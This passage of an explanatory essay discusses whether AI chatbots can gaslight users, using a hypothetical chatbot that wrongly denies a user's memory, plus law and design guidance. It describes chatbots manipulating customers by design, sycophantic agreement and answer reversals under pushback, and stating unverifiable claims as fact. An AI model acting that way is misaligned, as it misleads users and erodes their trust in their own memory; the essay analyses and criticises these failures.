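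The politicians' aims also differ from Gregory's. Rietdijk concedes that they usually want support and only rarely want people to doubt themselves. She answers that interpersonal gaslighters also have mixed motives, and that control is an underlying aim in both cases. Even so, a politician who wants to control a country doesn't necessarily want its citizens to distrust their memories.

### Does the wider use empty the word?

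If the word covers Gregory, a training manual and Fricker's book, we learn very little about something from hearing it called gaslighting. Abramson fears that people will lose sight of the particular wrong the word was coined to name. Rietdijk agrees that using the word too lightly would offend victims, but replies that politicians, like other gaslighters, have power over people who trust them, and that the label matters less than the harm. Knowing about gaslighting can help a confused citizen realise that she may not be at fault.

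The London Review of Books review argues that companies, like individuals, can gaslight people. In 2017, residents of Sarnia, Ontario, saw flames at an Imperial Oil refinery. A spokesman told them there was nothing to worry about, and as the fires continued, the company said "Nothing is happening". The environment ministry later noted unstable operating conditions there. The case is a weak counterexample to Abramson, who could hold the spokesman and his managers responsible. It is also doubtful that residents who could see the flames came to distrust their own eyes rather than Imperial Oil.

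A better defence of the wider use is that writers can say which sense of "gaslighting" they mean, and would then know what evidence they need. Abramson's sense requires evidence of what the alleged gaslighter was trying to do. Pohlhaus's requires evidence that someone faced unwarranted pressure to doubt herself, and Berenstain's requires evidence that an explanation hides the real causes of a harm. Writers would still need to investigate separately whether anyone lost self-trust.

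### A chatbot that wrongly corrects its user

On the intent view, Ruth's chatbot has made an error. Its reply resembles Gregory's denial of the letter, but as far as anyone knows it has no wish to stop her from disagreeing. The verdict changes if its makers designed it to behave this way. If a phone company instructs its customer service chatbot to tell people who complain about a price increase that they have misremembered the original offer, the company is manipulating its customers and using the chatbot much as Gregory used the watch.

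A company might also learn from complaints that its chatbot wrongly denies what customers remember, and decide not to fix the fault because of the expense. On the intent view, this isn't strictly gaslighting, because the company isn't trying to make anyone doubt herself. But it knows about the fault, and customers could reasonably blame the company almost as much as if it had planned the denials.

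Pohlhaus's definition covers Ruth's case if a chatbot counts as a practice or belongs to an institution. Kirk-Giannini's is harder to apply because it requires the gaslighter to communicate a claim intentionally. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis on how philosophers should treat AI systems as sources of testimony, holds that present-day systems probably lack such intentions. Kirk-Giannini could drop this condition and ask only whether a reasonable reader would take the chatbot's reply as a claim.

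Under his revised account, the verdict would then depend on how strongly the reply challenges Ruth's competence. People often forget what they typed six months ago, so being wrong about it is poor evidence of a failing memory. The challenge would be much stronger if the chatbot denied something she had typed a minute earlier, which would be like insisting that a yellow vase in good light is blue.

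| | Ruth's chatbot, which is wrong by accident | The phone company's chatbot, which is wrong by design |
|---|---|---|
| Abramson and Spear | An error | Gaslighting by the company, if it wants customers to distrust themselves |
| Stark | An error, because nobody is manipulating Ruth | Gaslighting by the company, if it also dodges the evidence |
| Kirk-Giannini | Not gaslighting unless a chatbot can intend to communicate | Gaslighting by the company, if the challenge to the customer's memory is strong enough |
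| Pohlhaus | Gaslighting, because the pressure is unwarranted | Gaslighting |

A customer who reads the same words has the same reason to doubt her memory whether the effect was intended or accidental. Intent matters when deciding whom to blame and how severely, but anyone who wants to protect users' self-trust has to look for the accidental cases too. These could be numerous, since a fault that affected only one conversation in 100,000 would still affect 1,000 in every 100 million.

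### How far to defer to an AI system

How much Ruth should doubt herself depends partly on how much authority the chatbot deserves. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be epistemic authorities in a functional sense. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise his argument, AI systems know things users don't, users can't see how the systems reach their answers, and users defer to them much as people defer to human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues the opposite, that AI systems can't have genuine expertise however accurate their predictions are.

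Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sides with Hauswald about some systems but asks how users should treat their answers. One possibility is that a reliable system's answer should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this is that if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgment will make her less accurate. Lange rejects it, partly because AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, so users have trouble noticing when they fail. He thinks a system's answer should count as one reason among others. By default users may defer strongly to a system that is clearly better than they are, but they should hold back or reconsider in any of four circumstances:

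1. The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system probably didn't take into account.

Ruth has good reason to hold back, since she remembers typing the note and the chatbot can no longer see it. A simple calculation, which is not Lange's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the chatbot is right about 90% of such yes-or-no questions and Ruth about 80%, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If she replaced her memory with the chatbot's answer, she would be 90% sure that she had never mentioned her brother. If she takes both her memory and its answer into account, the probability that the chatbot is right is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1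 × 0.8), or about 69%. If this memory is one of her clearest, the kind she gets right 97% of the time, that probability falls to about 22%, so she should trust her memory over the chatbot's answer.

### Can an AI system give recognition?

An epistemic authority is someone or something worth believing, while recognition is about how others treat Ruth. A good encyclopedia, for example, is an epistemic authority but doesn't recognise anyone.

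On a demanding view, only a being who can hold others answerable can recognise them. When Ruth's sister takes her word about the rent, she expects Ruth to have been careful, and she may ask for an explanation if Ruth was wrong. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reports a similar view that trust among scientists can exist only between agents who are accountable for their actions. The two arguments differ, because Koskinen is concerned with whom scientists can trust and not with who can recognise them. But a chatbot that writes "I trust your judgment" seems to fail both tests, because it can't answer for its own mistakes and will never feel let down by Ruth's.

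Someone who likes Hauswald's approach could define recognition by what it does. The thesis on AI testimony calls this kind of move the revisionary stance, which means revising concepts made for human beings so that they fit AI. The definition works fairly well for feedback. If a chatbot changes its answer when Ruth gives it a good reason and keeps it when she gives a bad one, she can learn something about the quality of her reasoning. The definition works less well for being relied on. Ruth looked up the week in her diary because her sister was going to act on what she said when deciding whether to lend their mother money, and a chatbot has no such decision to make.

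Users may feel recognised whichever view is correct. Anna, whom nobody helped to put her grief into words, might describe her miscarriage to a chatbot, be told that her grief made sense, and find it easier to talk to a friend the next day. On the causal account, the reply would have supported her self-trust even if the chatbot understood nothing, but on the constitutive account she would still lack something until other people took her seriously. A sycophantic chatbot might also tell someone that an unreasonable grievance made sense.

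Similarly, on the demanding view, a chatbot that ignores every correction Ruth makes isn't withholding recognition from her, because it can't give any. It can still wear down her confidence, and if its makers could have prevented this, she has a complaint against them.

### What follows for design

Designers can reduce the risk without settling these disputes. Ruth's chatbot could have written, "I can't see our conversations from before June, so I don't know whether you mentioned your brother. If you saved the old messages, they should settle it." The chatbot would then be admitting what it doesn't know, without casting doubt on her memory, and directing her to evidence that doesn't depend on either of them. If it had a record that contradicted her, it could show her the record and let her compare it with her memory.

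Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, similarly want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty and draw on diverse sources. These proposals are untested and can go wrong. If a chatbot adds "I may be mistaken" to every reply, the phrase does not help users notice the doubtful ones. Expressions of uncertainty are useful only if the chatbot uses them more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

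Designers also have to avoid making a chatbot too compliant. Alnasser and colleagues cite research in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a user just asked "are you sure?" A company that trains its chatbot to stand firm should test it both with users who are right and with users who are wrong, because the training could also make it insist on its mistakes.

Chatbots already refer users to outside experts or sources on some subjects. In the experiment by Alnasser and colleagues, models that faced an objection did so in 57% of replies about health advice, but in only 6% of replies about facts. Someone who disputes a date could use a link to the document in which it appears, even if she doesn't need an expert.

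The advice against questioning a user's faculties has exceptions. If someone tells a chatbot that she keeps getting lost on the way home, it shouldn't reassure her that her memory is fine. It can suggest that she see a doctor, because repeatedly getting lost on the way home, unlike merely disagreeing with a chatbot, is a symptom.

### Law and company guidelines

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some of these cases. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective *or the effect* of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

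The words "or the effect" make the rule broader than Abramson's account, and a recital to the Act adds that a company needn't have intended the significant harm. But the word "purposefully" still applies to the technique. The rule would probably cover the phone company's chatbot if enough money was at stake, but probably not Ruth's chatbot, because its mistake wasn't a technique. Article 5(1)(a) also would not apply if Ruth came to doubt her memory but decided nothing differently, since the Act doesn't treat lost self-trust as enough by itself.

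AI companies' own guidelines are in some ways broader. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, not to flatter them, and to express uncertainty where it matters. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' epistemic autonomy, which includes encouraging independent thinking over reliance on Claude and respecting people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence.

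The rules against manipulation in these documents would not have helped Ruth, because a chatbot can mislead her about her memory without any agenda. The rules about uncertainty are more relevant, since the chatbot stated as fact something it could not check. Companies could test compliance by giving a model accurate reports of conversations it can no longer see and counting how often it tells the user she is mistaken.
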